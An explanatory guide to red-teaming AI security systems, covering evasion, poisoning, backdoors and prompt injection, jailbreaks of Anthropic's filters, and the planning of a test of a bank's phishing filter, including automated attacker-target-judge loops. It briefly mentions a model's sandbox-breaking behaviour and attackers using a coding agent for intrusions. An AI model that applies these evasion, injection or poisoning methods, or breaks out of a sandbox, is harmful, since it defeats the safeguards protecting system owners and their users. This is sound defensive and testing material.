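# Testing AI Security Systems with Simulated Attacks, Before and After Deployment

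## What AI security systems do and how they are attacked

An AI security system is an AI model or agent used to detect, block or investigate attacks. Banks use them to catch fraud, and companies use them to find malware and intruders on their networks. More recently, AI developers have put them in front of their other models to prevent misuse.

Unlike most AI models, AI security systems have opponents who try to make them fail. The handwriting that a postcode reader must recognise changes little in a year, but attackers earn money when a malware detector fails and keep changing their malware until it does. Accuracy on last year's examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a security system will do, so owners also test it with simulated attacks. These are carried out by a red team, which consists of people or programs authorised to attack the system so that its owner can find and fix weaknesses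 before real attackers exploit them.

### Detectors, filters and agents

A detector takes in a file, a message, an image or a stream of network traffic and classifies it as harmful or harmless. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue by the US standards institute NIST of attacks on AI, describes a commercial detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that trick people into giving up passwords. Several models each examine a different aspect of a page's image, and if the result is uncertain, the page goes to a human analyst. Malware scanners, intrusion detectors and the deepfake checks in online identity verification do the same job on other data.

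A filter guards another AI model by checking what users ask, what the model answers, or both, and blocking what the developer has prohibited. The filter in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* protects the company's Claude models, chiefly against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A small classifier called a probe screens every exchange using the numbers that Claude computes while answering. This takes very little extra computation, since Claude computes those numbers anyway. Exchanges that the probe flags go on to a larger classifier, which examines the question and answer together. Because a flag from the probe leads only to this second check, the developer can set the probe to flag even slightly suspicious exchanges without annoying many users.

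Agents that investigate alerts are the newest of the three. Detectors in a large company raise more alerts than its staff can read, and most of those alerts are false. Google sells an agent that does the first review. According to Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent*, it searches the company's logs, refines its searches as it goes, and returns a verdict of true or false alarm with an explanation. Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026), in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents*, report that the agent has processed more than 5 million alerts and takes 60 seconds for an analysis that typically takes a person 30 minutes. These figures come from the vendor and don't measure how often the verdicts were right.

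### How attackers beat them

Evasion means changing an attack so that a detector classifies it as harmless. The changes can be crude. Researchers went through 4,600 pages that the phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that someone had altered to fool it. Vassilev and colleagues note that the attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of using the mathematical optimisation common in the research literature. The sample held only uncertain cases, so it doesn't show how many altered pages passed as harmless. ID.me, a company that checks faces for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. Evasion of a filter on a language model is usually called jailbreaking.

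Poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from. Security systems are unusually exposed to it because their owners keep retraining them on incoming data to counter drift, the loss of accuracy as attacks or normal activity change. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Google's Gmail service to try to mistrain its spam filter. Others submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service where security companies share malware samples, and caused the service to misclassify that family.

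Prompt injection is an attack on systems built from language models. The attacker hides text in material that the model will read, worded so that the model follows the attacker instead of its owner. The weakness comes from the structure of language models, which receive instructions and data through the same channel. Researchers have used such text to make models give false summaries, suppress sources or stop using a search tool. An agent that investigates alerts is vulnerable because attackers wrote part of what it has to read.

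An attacker can also flood the system's owner with false alarms. One way is to poison the training data. In research from 2008, the attackers filled spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, and the spam filter trained on it began to flag ordinary messages. Another way needs no access to the training data. The attacker triggers many harmless but suspicious-looking events, so the alert for the real attack sits in a queue with the false ones. In both cases, the system may still detect attacks while the people who monitor it start to ignore its alerts.

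The difficulty of an attack depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the model's design and its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing about the system and can only send inputs and look at the results. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between, such as knowing the design but not the trained parameters. Black-box attacks can still work. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and then use that attack on the real system, which is roughly how researchers got past the email protection of the security company Proofpoint. Testers use white-box attacks to see how the system performs in the worst case.

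### Detection rate and false alarm rate

Each verdict of a security system has one of four outcomes. The table works them out for an agent from Microsoft that sorts the emails which employees report as suspicious. In Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, about 12% of a random sample of such emails were malicious. The trial assumed, in line with Microsoft's internal measurements, that the agent flags 80% of the malicious emails and that 80% of what it flags is malicious. For 1,000 reported emails that comes to:

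| | Agent flags it | Agent lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email (120) | 96 caught | 24 missed |
| Harmless email (880) | 24 false alarms | 856 rightly passed |

The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real attacks that the system flags, here 96 of 120, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags, here 24 of 880, or 2.7%. The two rates have to be read together, because a system that flags every event has a detection rate of 100%.

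Whether a 2.7% false alarm rate is low depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose that only one event in a thousand is an attack, as might be true of raw network traffic. The same two rates would then produce 80 caught attacks and about 2,700 false alarms per 100,000 events. For a filter on a popular AI model, even a fraction of a percent can be too high. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the research paper behind Anthropic's filter, reports that the first version refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which limited its practical use. The successor refused 0.05% of harmless queries in a month of live traffic.

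Misses are especially harmful with Microsoft's agent, because it closes emails it classes as harmless without an analyst seeing them. Having analysts review those emails would be only a partial safeguard. In a trial with 167 analysts, Bono falsified some of the agent's verdicts. Analysts who saw a malicious email with a false "harmless" verdict missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who worked without the agent.

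Published detection rates also depend on which cases are counted. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation it has just had. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flags 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, so the figure leaves out harmful conversations that both missed. Small samples can also make a system look better than it is. In Bono's trial, the agent made no mistakes on the 93 original emails, but only 11 of them were malicious. An agent that catches 80% of attacks would catch all 11 about one time in twelve.

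### Five kinds of test

People use "red-teaming" for almost any of the following, so it pays to ask which one a report describes.

A vulnerability scan looks for known weaknesses without attacking anything. In *Offensive Security for AI Systems*, Harguess and Ward (2025) start the scan with an inventory of data, models, software and interfaces, which the tester checks against lists of known problems. The scan is broad and suits routine use. It might find an outdated software library, but it will not show what an attacker could do with that library, alone or combined with other small faults.

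In a penetration test, testers attack the system, usually a copy of it, within a scope agreed beforehand. They can prove that a weakness is real and demonstrate the damage it could cause. The test doesn't cover anything outside the agreed scope, and because the defenders normally know about the test, it is weak evidence of whether they would notice an intruder.

A red-team exercise gives the attackers a goal, such as stealing a model or getting past a guard, and lets them choose the route within legal and ethical limits. The defenders often get no warning. This test comes closest to a real attack and includes staff and procedures. It is also slow and covers only the few routes the team picked, so a failure to get in does not prove that there is no way in. By these definitions, much AI red-teaming is closer to penetration testing. For example, Anthropic reports that more than 1,700 hours and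 198,000 attempts against a single component, its filter, turned up one high-risk weakness.

An attack simulation is a repeatable imitation of a real attacker's actions, run to see whether defences detect and stop them. Ramsey and Chakravarty describe one in which an AI agent replayed a recent attack that had spread through Axios, a software library. Google's detection rules caught the middle of the attack but missed the point of entry and the final connection back to the attacker. The owner can see from such a result exactly which rules to write, and can run the same simulation again the next day. A simulation covers only the behaviour that someone has scripted. Google also used synthetic log entries, so the exercise tested the rules but not whether the company's sensors would have recorded the events.

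A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a score, and it is most useful for comparing systems. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) compares how often three filters missed harmful prompts at the input stage: 56.2% for OpenAI's moderation filter, 40.8% for Llama Guard 4 and 13.7% for the paper's own system. These results help rank the filters, but the percentages are not miss rates for everyday attacks, because the set contained only prompts already known to draw an unsafe answer from the target model. A benchmark can also expose an obvious weakness. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), a classifier meant to send suspicious requests for extra protection cleared 116 of 300 harmful ones as safe, and the researchers dropped it. They then tested the remaining defences with an adaptive attacker, which, unlike a benchmark, revised its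 prompts over up to ten attempts. This kind of testing matters because attacks designed for a particular defence can break it. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that broke 13 published defences this way.

### Two meanings of "sandbox"

To a security engineer, a sandbox is an isolated computer, real or virtual, in which suspicious software can run without harming anything else. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) uses the word in this sense. A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited legal arrangement in which a company tests a product under a regulator's supervision. It does not by itself isolate the product, which may be running on live systems with real customers. People usually confuse the two meanings because a company can take part in a regulatory sandbox and also run its simulated attacks inside a security sandbox.

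### Where the practice comes from

Red teams date from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. Computer security borrowed the idea, and in the 2010s companies began to automate part of it with software that runs imitation attacks on their networks on a schedule. Research on fooling learning systems developed separately. Researchers had evaded spam filters by 2004 and poisoned a generator of worm signatures in 2006, but organised red-teaming of AI models is much more recent. The two fields still overlap very little. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. No cyber paper reported an attack on an AI component, and no AI paper reported a scanning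 stage. The paper argues that the two fields should merge because attackers take the weakest link, whether or not it is AI. Others think AI differs too much from other software for that. The case for merging looks strong for AI security systems, because they are models wrapped in ordinary software.

### Why one test before release is not enough

Vassilev and colleagues write that evaluations measure a model's vulnerabilities "at a particular moment in time". For some systems, the results soon go out of date. In June 2026 the US government put export controls on Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, after researchers at Amazon got past its safeguards and obtained software vulnerabilities and, in one case, a working exploit. Anthropic maintained that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, but it trained a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls after 19 days. *Anthropic's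 Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, a figure that doesn't cover other techniques, and that it also flags more harmless requests in everyday programming.

Anthropic kept changing the filter's settings. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's blocks on biology by about 85% to reduce false alarms. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as before, and they may well be, but a count of blocked requests can't confirm this, because it falls both when there are fewer false alarms and when the filter misses more harmful requests. After these changes, a test report from early June no longer described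 the current filter.

An AI security system's task can change, as well as its model. Microsoft has begun to extend its phishing agent, under a new name, to alerts about user identities and cloud services, but Bono's trial used only emails.

Attackers also change, often because a system has been released. The people who tried to poison Gmail and VirusTotal began once the systems were in use, expecting the next update to include their samples. Many weaknesses of AI models have no known fix, so repairs tend to be partial. Sinha and colleagues advise owners to put other layers of defence around the model and make attacks take more effort. Meanwhile, attacks are getting easier for other reasons. In late 2025 Anthropic reported that suspected state-sponsored attackers had used its coding agent in attempts to break into roughly thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. Zhang and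 colleagues write that by September 2026 criminal groups and hacktivists were running similar campaigns. A threat model (the written statement of an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget) that listed such methods as available only to states would have gone out of date in less than a year.

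## Planning the test: the attacker, the target and the pass mark

Before the first simulated attack, the system's owner and the red team agree on a written plan. The plan specifies which decision the test must inform, which parts of the system the team may attack, what kind of attacker the team imitates, how many attempts the team gets, what result counts as a pass, and who may stop the test.

A hypothetical bank uses an AI phishing filter that reads one million incoming messages a day, of which about 1,000 are phishing. The filter scores each message between 0 and 1 and holds those that score above a threshold. An analyst reviews each held message and releases or deletes it. After a deletion, the system removes copies from other inboxes. Staff can report phishing that got through, and the supplier retrains the model on these reports every month.

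### The decision and the scope

The bank has to decide whether this filter should replace its old one, which blocks only known bad senders and links. It could release the new filter, run it alongside the old one for a while, or send it back to the supplier. The plan should match each choice to a test result, because the test is of little use if the bank would release the filter whatever the team found.

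CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024 and published a critical summary in 2025. One complaint was that people treat red-teaming as an assurance of safety, which it can't give. Participants also agreed that the field has no established best practices. Most exercises test a single model in isolation, while much of the harm that people worry about depends on the system around it. Companies publish little about their testing, partly for sound security reasons, so outsiders can't tell a thorough exercise from a shallow one. Companies also have little outside incentive to improve. Legal liability might help, but harm from AI outputs is hard to quantify.

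The summary reports a discussion, mainly about generative models, and doesn't show how common these faults are. The evidence on secrecy is firmer. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, and found published reports that mention red-teaming but don't describe the testers' instructions at all.

CSET also suggests attacking a system with and without its safeguard. The bank can do this with little extra work by sending every attack message through the old filter as well. If the old filter stops 60 of 100 messages and the new one stops 65, the AI has added very little.

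The test should cover everything an attack has to get past. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) describes Facebook's spam defence as having four layers, which look for automation, illegitimate access, abnormal behaviour and finally prohibited content. Research papers usually attack only a content classifier. Testing that classifier alone would overstate the attacker's chances, because a real spammer must pass all four layers and usually can't tell which one stopped them. Testing a model alone can also understate the attacker's chances. In one attack the paper discusses, researchers exploited the step that prepares an image for the model, so the model correctly classified a picture that was no longer the one submitted.

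The bank's test therefore covers the sender checks, text extraction, model, threshold, analysts, automatic deletion and staff reports. It leaves out the supplier's computers, which the bank has no right to attack, and how many employees would click on a phishing link, which needs a separate exercise. The bank records these exclusions and the reasons for them in the plan, so that nobody later assumes that a pass covers them.

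### The threat model

Apruzzese and colleagues want the threat model to cover every component of the system, and they show that the usual labels are ambiguous. A "white-box" attacker knows the training data in some papers but not in others, and one paper's "black-box" attacker trained a model on exactly the same data as the target. The researchers recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component, and whether "access" means reading, changing or only querying it.

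How much an attacker learns also depends on the form of the output. An attacker who sees a score fall from 0.62 to 0.58 knows that the last change helped, but would learn almost nothing from seeing only that nobody clicked.

The bank can use the NIST taxonomy as a checklist. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six attacker capabilities, which concern the training data, its labels, the model, the inputs it receives in use, the source code and the ability to query the system. The bank asks who could have each one. Anyone can send the bank an email, so every attacker controls inputs. A criminal with a stolen staff account can add labelled training data by filing false reports. Changing the model or its code would take an insider or a break-in at the supplier. No outsider can query the bank's filter and see a score, but a criminal could buy the same product and practise on that.

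Poisoning can require little data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, in language models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That figure may not hold for a phishing filter, but it is a reason to state a poisoning budget as a number of messages rather than a percentage of the training data.

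### Choosing scenarios from the catalogues

Microsoft's AI red team plans a test by starting from the damage an attacker could do and then working out the routes to it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) recommends this order because it is more likely to produce findings that matter in practice. The team describes each attack by its system, actor, techniques, weakness and impact.

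For the bank, the impact might be that a criminal signs in as a payments clerk. To do that, the criminal needs the clerk's password. Getting it requires the clerk to open a fake sign-in page, which means a message with the link must reach the clerk's inbox. The actor is a criminal group, and the suspected weakness is that the filter misreads messages with altered wording or images. The bank can now look up each step in a catalogue.

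MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains two of them. ATT&CK records what attackers have done in real intrusions, sorted into tactics (the stages of an attack) and techniques (the methods used at each stage). The October edition of MITRE's *Updates* (2026) counts 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks. The bank uses ATT&CK for what happens before and after the filter, such as how criminals find out who the clerks are and what they do with a stolen password. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Fraud Fighters Unite with MITRE F3* (2026) presents a newer catalogue of fraud techniques, which fraud and security analysts built together from real cases. The bank can use it for the last stage, when money moves.

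ATLAS, the other MITRE catalogue, covers attacks on AI systems. It includes the evasion of Proofpoint's email protection, a close precedent for the bank. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a "feasible" technique has worked in research, a "demonstrated" one has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and a "realized" one has appeared in a real incident. The bank can prioritize realized techniques, then demonstrated ones, and include feasible ones only where the damage would be severe.

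The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by what the attacker wants and can do, and it includes attacks known only from laboratories. That makes it a good last check for gaps. The three attacker goals it lists are to make a system give wrong results, to make it unusable and to extract private information. The bank had considered only phishing that gets past its filter. It now adds an attacker who files false reports to train the filter to hold ordinary mail, and it leaves the extraction of private information to a separate test.

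Planning reveals some weaknesses before any attack is run. The bank's analysts can check 1,500 held messages a day, so a few thousand decoys would swamp them. The bank can deal with that before the test, for instance by grouping near-identical messages.

All these catalogues miss attacks that nobody noticed or that the victim kept quiet about. In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". Attacks on AI may have been rare, but a successful evasion is also likely to go unreported. A list of techniques also doesn't show how often attackers use each one, or that this particular bank retrains its filter on staff reports.

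A technique also comes in many variants, and a filter that stops one may miss another. Security teams often chart the ATT&CK techniques they can detect. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a method for going beyond such charts to measure the depth and quality of detection. The bank reserves a quarter of its attempts for attacks that the testers invent themselves.

The plan should name the version of each catalogue, because the entries change. In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic into two (*Updates*, 2026). ATLAS now has monthly releases, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques.

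### A realistic attacker or a fully informed one

The red team can imitate either the criminals the bank is likely to meet or an attacker who knows everything about the filter. Researchers have mostly chosen the second, and often give this attacker the model's gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect the score.

Apruzzese and colleagues think this has led research away from practice. They argue that attackers use the method that works with the least effort. Of the 100 altered phishing pages mentioned earlier, 25 changed the look of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped the image. Phishers have used such tricks against text-recognition software for decades. Yet of 88 papers on attacks and defences at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and only 20% experimented on real systems.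 On this view, a company with a limited budget should test the common attacks first.

Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly found that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't normally query these detectors, and the traffic measurements they use are so closely linked that an attacker can't freely change one.

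The evidence from the phishing pages is weaker than it looks, though. Apruzzese and colleagues admit they can't be certain how the attackers made the pages. Their sample left out pages that had passed as harmless, which would include the most skilful evasions. Their argument also rests on what skilled work cost in 2022. AI agents have since made some of that work much cheaper, and ATT&CK now includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

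Testers also have a good reason to use gradients even if criminals never do. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker without gradients who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Gradients direct much the same search better, so a tester who uses them may find in an afternoon what would take a patient criminal a month.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives the more general case for testing with an informed attacker, an idea that goes back to a rule of nineteenth-century cryptography. The result reflects the strength of the defence if the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, whereas a good result against a weaker attacker may only mean that the attacker was weak.

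The two sides are closer than the title *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that research should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they disagree with the other side about how a company should spend its money.

For most owners, it makes sense to give the testers full access first and then reduce it. The owner already has the information and can hand it over in a day, so the testers don't have to rediscover it. Removing access one piece at a time then shows what the defence depends on. If 80% of attacks succeeded while the testers could see the score, and 10% once they couldn't, the bank would know that the score must stay secret and roughly how much a leak would weaken the defence. A test can also run in the opposite order. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a study of FlowLens, a system that analyses network traffic, which began with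 attackers unaware of the system and then gave them more information. But if a test in that order runs out of time, the worst case goes untested.

The bank plans two phases with different testers, since people can't forget what they have seen. It may repair the filter between the phases but not during the second, which counts towards the pass mark. This is its threat model in full:

| | Fully informed attacker | Criminal group |
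|---|---|---|
| Goal | A payments clerk receives a convincing message with a working link to a fake sign-in page; or the filter learns to hold ordinary mail | The same |
| Knowledge | Perfect: sender checks, text extraction, model, threshold, analysts' instructions | Limited: the product's name and public documents; zero knowledge of the threshold and the bank's own settings |
| Access | Reads the model and sees every score on a copy of the system; can't change the model or its code | Sends email from outside and sees only whether someone opens the link; can buy the same product and practise on it |
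| Training data | Up to 100 false reports from one stolen staff account | The same |
| Budget | Two people, two weeks, unlimited queries | Two people, six weeks, 1,000 practice queries, ten messages per campaign |

### The number of attempts

An attack success rate means little without the number of attempts. If a filter misses 2% of attack messages and the misses are independent, the chance that at least one message gets through is 18% with ten messages and 87% with a hundred. Real attempts aren't independent, because near-copies tend to fail together and a good attacker learns from failures, but more attempts still improve the attacker's chances. The bank settles on 200 campaigns, each with one target and up to ten messages, and counts a campaign as successful if any message succeeds.

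Some tests also need to repeat the same attempt. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) points out that a single run is not enough because AI models can respond differently to the same input, and it lets users choose the number of runs according to risk and cost. A language-model agent that investigates alerts would usually need repeated runs, but the bank's filter doesn't, because it gives the same message the same score every time.

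The number of queries is also a poor measure of effort. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The team that used 320 won, but its two members finished on the last of the 42 days, while one person working alone finished by day 12 with 608 queries. The plan should therefore limit people, skills and working time as well as queries. The bank gave its criminal group two people and six weeks, based on the winning team. That is probably generous, since the winners spent part of the time watching other teams' results, and the contest showed everyone the detectors' scores.

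The wording of the testers' instructions affects the result. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions into 45 versions, gave them to the same AI attacker and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than those in between. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The effect on human testers may be different. Still, putting the exact instructions in the plan takes almost no effort and lets testers use them again at the next test.

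### The pass mark

The bank must fix the pass mark before it sees any results, because afterwards everyone involved will have reasons to find the result good enough. They could easily do so by picking figures from different thresholds. Suppose the filter catches 98.4% of phishing at one threshold, with a false alarm rate of 0.09%, and 96.5% at a stricter one, with a false alarm rate of 0.04%. A report that quoted 98.4% and 0.04% together would be misleading, because the filter doesn't achieve both at either threshold. The plan therefore also fixes the threshold, and the filter has to meet the limits for both detection and false alarms at that setting.

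No catalogue supplies the numbers. Vassilev and colleagues make no recommendation on acceptable risk because it depends too much on the use. They do note that security detectors need very few misses and very few false alarms at once, which is hard to achieve. At the 2.7% false alarm rate of Microsoft's phishing agent, the bank's filter would hold about 27,000 harmless messages a day. The bank works instead from what its analysts can handle and what a successful attack would cost. Its pass mark is:

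| Measure | Limit | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate on recent, ordinary phishing | At least 98% | At most 20 of 1,000 phishing messages a day get through |
| False alarm rate on harmless mail | At most 0.05% | About 500 harmless messages held a day |
| Attack success rate per campaign, criminal group | At most 30% | At most 60 of 200 campaigns |
| Both rates after retraining on the false reports | Same limits | The poisoning has not pushed the filter below standard |

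The filter must meet all four limits. At the first two limits, it would hold about 1,480 messages a day, just under the 1,500 that the analysts can check. The 30% limit for campaigns is stricter than it looks because each campaign has ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a filter at that limit would miss about 3.5% of messages written to evade it, compared with 2% of ordinary phishing. The bank accepts this higher rate because a clerk's password alone can't release a payment. Since 200 campaigns give only an estimate, the bank must also state in the plan how much statistical uncertainty it will accept.

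A campaign succeeds only if a message reaches the clerk's inbox, the link works and a judge who doesn't know which messages are attacks finds it believable. A message that an analyst wrongly releases counts as delivered. The test needs the judge because an attacker can get almost any message past a filter by mangling it until no one would fall for it. Apruzzese, Conti and Wang ran two studies with 470 participants on how people see phishing pages altered to evade detectors, because earlier work had mostly tested such pages only against the detectors.

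The test with the fully informed attacker has no pass mark. Testers with unlimited queries will almost certainly find some way through, so a pass mark would only measure how long they kept trying. Instead, the bank must repair each weakness they find or accept it in writing, naming the person who accepted it.

### Who may stop the test

Either the bank's head of email operations or the leader of the red team can stop the test at any time, without giving reasons first. They must stop it if a test message reaches someone outside the agreed group, if real mail goes missing or if a real attack begins. Every test message carries a hidden identifier so the bank can find and delete them all within minutes.

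The plan must also include rules for a test that is stopped early. The head of email operations may want the filter released and could stop a test that is going badly. So a stopped test never counts as a pass, the results so far stay on record, and the bank's chief risk officer decides whether to resume. If the bank takes part in a regulatory sandbox, these rules also go into the sandbox plan, and the regulator may also want the power to stop the test.

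## Choosing the attackers: scripts, people and AI

With the plan agreed, the bank has to decide who or what will attack the filter. Scripts can replay known attacks, people can devise new ones, and AI models can now do some of both.

| Source | Cost | Coverage | Repeatability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | Low once written; the software is often free | Many known techniques, in the variants someone has written | High, if the tester resets everything between runs | None |
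| People | High, by the hour or in prize money | A few routes in depth, including staff and procedures | Low | High, but uneven from one tester to the next |
| AI | Computing time, plus people to supervise | Many targets at once, with odd gaps | Moderate: the tester can repeat the set-up, but the attacker may take another route | Limited in 2025, much higher by late 2026 |

### Scripts that replay known attacks

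An attack simulation tool runs known attack techniques, stored as small programs, on test machines. Atomic Red Team, a free library, consists mostly of short tests that each exercise one ATT&CK technique. MITRE's Caldera, also free, chains techniques together. The tester installs a small program on a test machine and picks a profile, a set of techniques typical of one kind of attacker. Caldera runs a technique, records what it finds, such as a list of accounts, and uses that in a later step. According to *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), Caldera plans the stages after a break-in. Later tools, including Atomic Red Team, cover more techniques but follow fixed procedures whatever the defenders do.

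Caldera therefore suits an AI intrusion detector better than the bank's phishing filter. For the filter, the bank can write a simpler script that resends 1,000 recent phishing messages, some with preset changes to wording or images, and records which ones the filter held.

Finding out what the defence did takes more work on a network. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, describe how they did this for Microsoft Defender XDR, a product that monitors computers for signs of attack and can isolate a machine or lock an account by itself. They used an automated attacker that chooses its own route through the network and is sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. The attack tool records the time, machine and ATT&CK label of every step. After the run, a program collects Defender's records and each machine's Windows logs, because some events appear reliably only in the Windows logs.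 It then looks for events on the same machine within a set time of each attack step, allowing for delays and differences between clocks. The same matching works for scripted attacks.

An attack step can have four outcomes. If it leaves no trace, the owner needs a better sensor. If the system logs it without raising an alert, the owner needs a new detection rule or a retrained model. If the system raises an alert, someone has to check whether an analyst would have acted in time. If the system blocks the step, the tester still has to find out which part of the system blocked it. Defender's AI component acts alongside the owner's rules, and the owner can't see how it reaches its decisions.

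Even a well-controlled attack can give misleading results. In Prinos and Brush's early trials, alerts left over from previous runs raised the machines' risk scores, so Defender locked accounts and isolated machines before the attack had progressed. Several runs in a row produced almost no data. Anyone comparing them with the first run might have concluded that the defences had improved. The researchers now close old alerts, release isolated machines and restore the original settings between runs, though a person still has to unlock the accounts.

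Testers can also easily overrate a script's coverage. Prinos and Brush cite a 2024 study in which the detection rules of three suppliers covered about 48% to 55% of ATT&CK techniques, and even a covered technique could get through in a real attack. They also cite an analysis of MITRE's product tests, covering 37 suppliers, which concluded that alerts about single steps don't provide enough confidence for a product to act on them. A script that runs its techniques one at a time can't show whether the system would have connected them, so the tester should run at least some of them as a realistic chain.

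### Expert teams, outsiders and contests

People can invent attacks that are not in any library, but their results vary widely. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to look for weaknesses in a university's computer science networks, which have about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 weaknesses. Each tester found at least one critical weakness, but their totals ranged from 3 to 13. Most of them found the same two weaknesses, while most of the other weaknesses were each found by only one or two testers. Hiring only one of these testers would have revealed about a quarter of the 49 at best.

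This is a good reason to hire two testers with different backgrounds before paying one tester for twice as long. Outsiders help for the same reason, since a company's own team tends to share the assumptions of the people who built the system. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts. Regional experts can test in other languages, which matters because most training and testing of AI is in English, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026). If the bank has customers or staff who write in Polish, it needs someone who can write a believable phishing message in Polish.

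Contests can reach skilled attackers whom a company would not think to hire. Gray Swan, which tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, runs an online platform called Arena where participants compete to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. The company relaunched the platform in October 2026 with its largest contest so far, which offered $300,000 in prizes. Participants attacked AI agents with prompt injection, which also threatens agents that investigate alerts.

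At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for professional penetration testers, $300,000 would buy 5,000 hours of work. A contest pays only for results and may be better value, but the sponsor can't control how many capable people take part or which weaknesses they look for. If a contest produces few successful attacks, the system may be strong, or the good attackers may have stayed away. The second explanation is becoming more likely. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did in 2024, and that fewer people are now able and willing to try.

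A public contest would be a poor choice for the bank, because criminals could enter it and practise. Gray Swan also runs private ones, with vetted participants who sign non-disclosure agreements.

None of this is easy to repeat, because testers learn from earlier attempts, teams change, and a contest draws a different crowd each year. If attacks succeed less often the next year, the bank can't tell from that alone whether the filter improved or the testers got worse.

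### The loop of attacker, target and judge

Most AI attackers use a loop with three parts: a model that writes attacks, the target, and a judge that decides whether an attack worked. For the bank's filter, it would run like this:

1. The tester gives the attacker model a goal and a limit: get a convincing message with a working link into a test clerk's inbox within ten attempts.
2. The attacker model writes a message.
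3. A control program sends the message to a copy of the filter and records the response.
4. The judge decides whether the message met the goal, and may add a score or a reason.
5. The control program passes the response and the verdict back to the attacker model, which writes a new message. The loop ends when an attack succeeds or the attempts run out.

The judge can be a rule, a person or another model. A rule can check whether a message reached the inbox, but only a person or a model can judge whether a clerk would believe it. The threat model determines what the control program passes back in the last step.

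This simple loop follows one line of attempts and can get stuck on a bad idea, whereas a search follows several at once. The program might produce fifty variants of a message, keep the five that came closest to passing the filter, and produce new variants of those. Because a search needs graded feedback, it suits the bank's fully informed attacker, who sees the filter's score, better than the criminal group.

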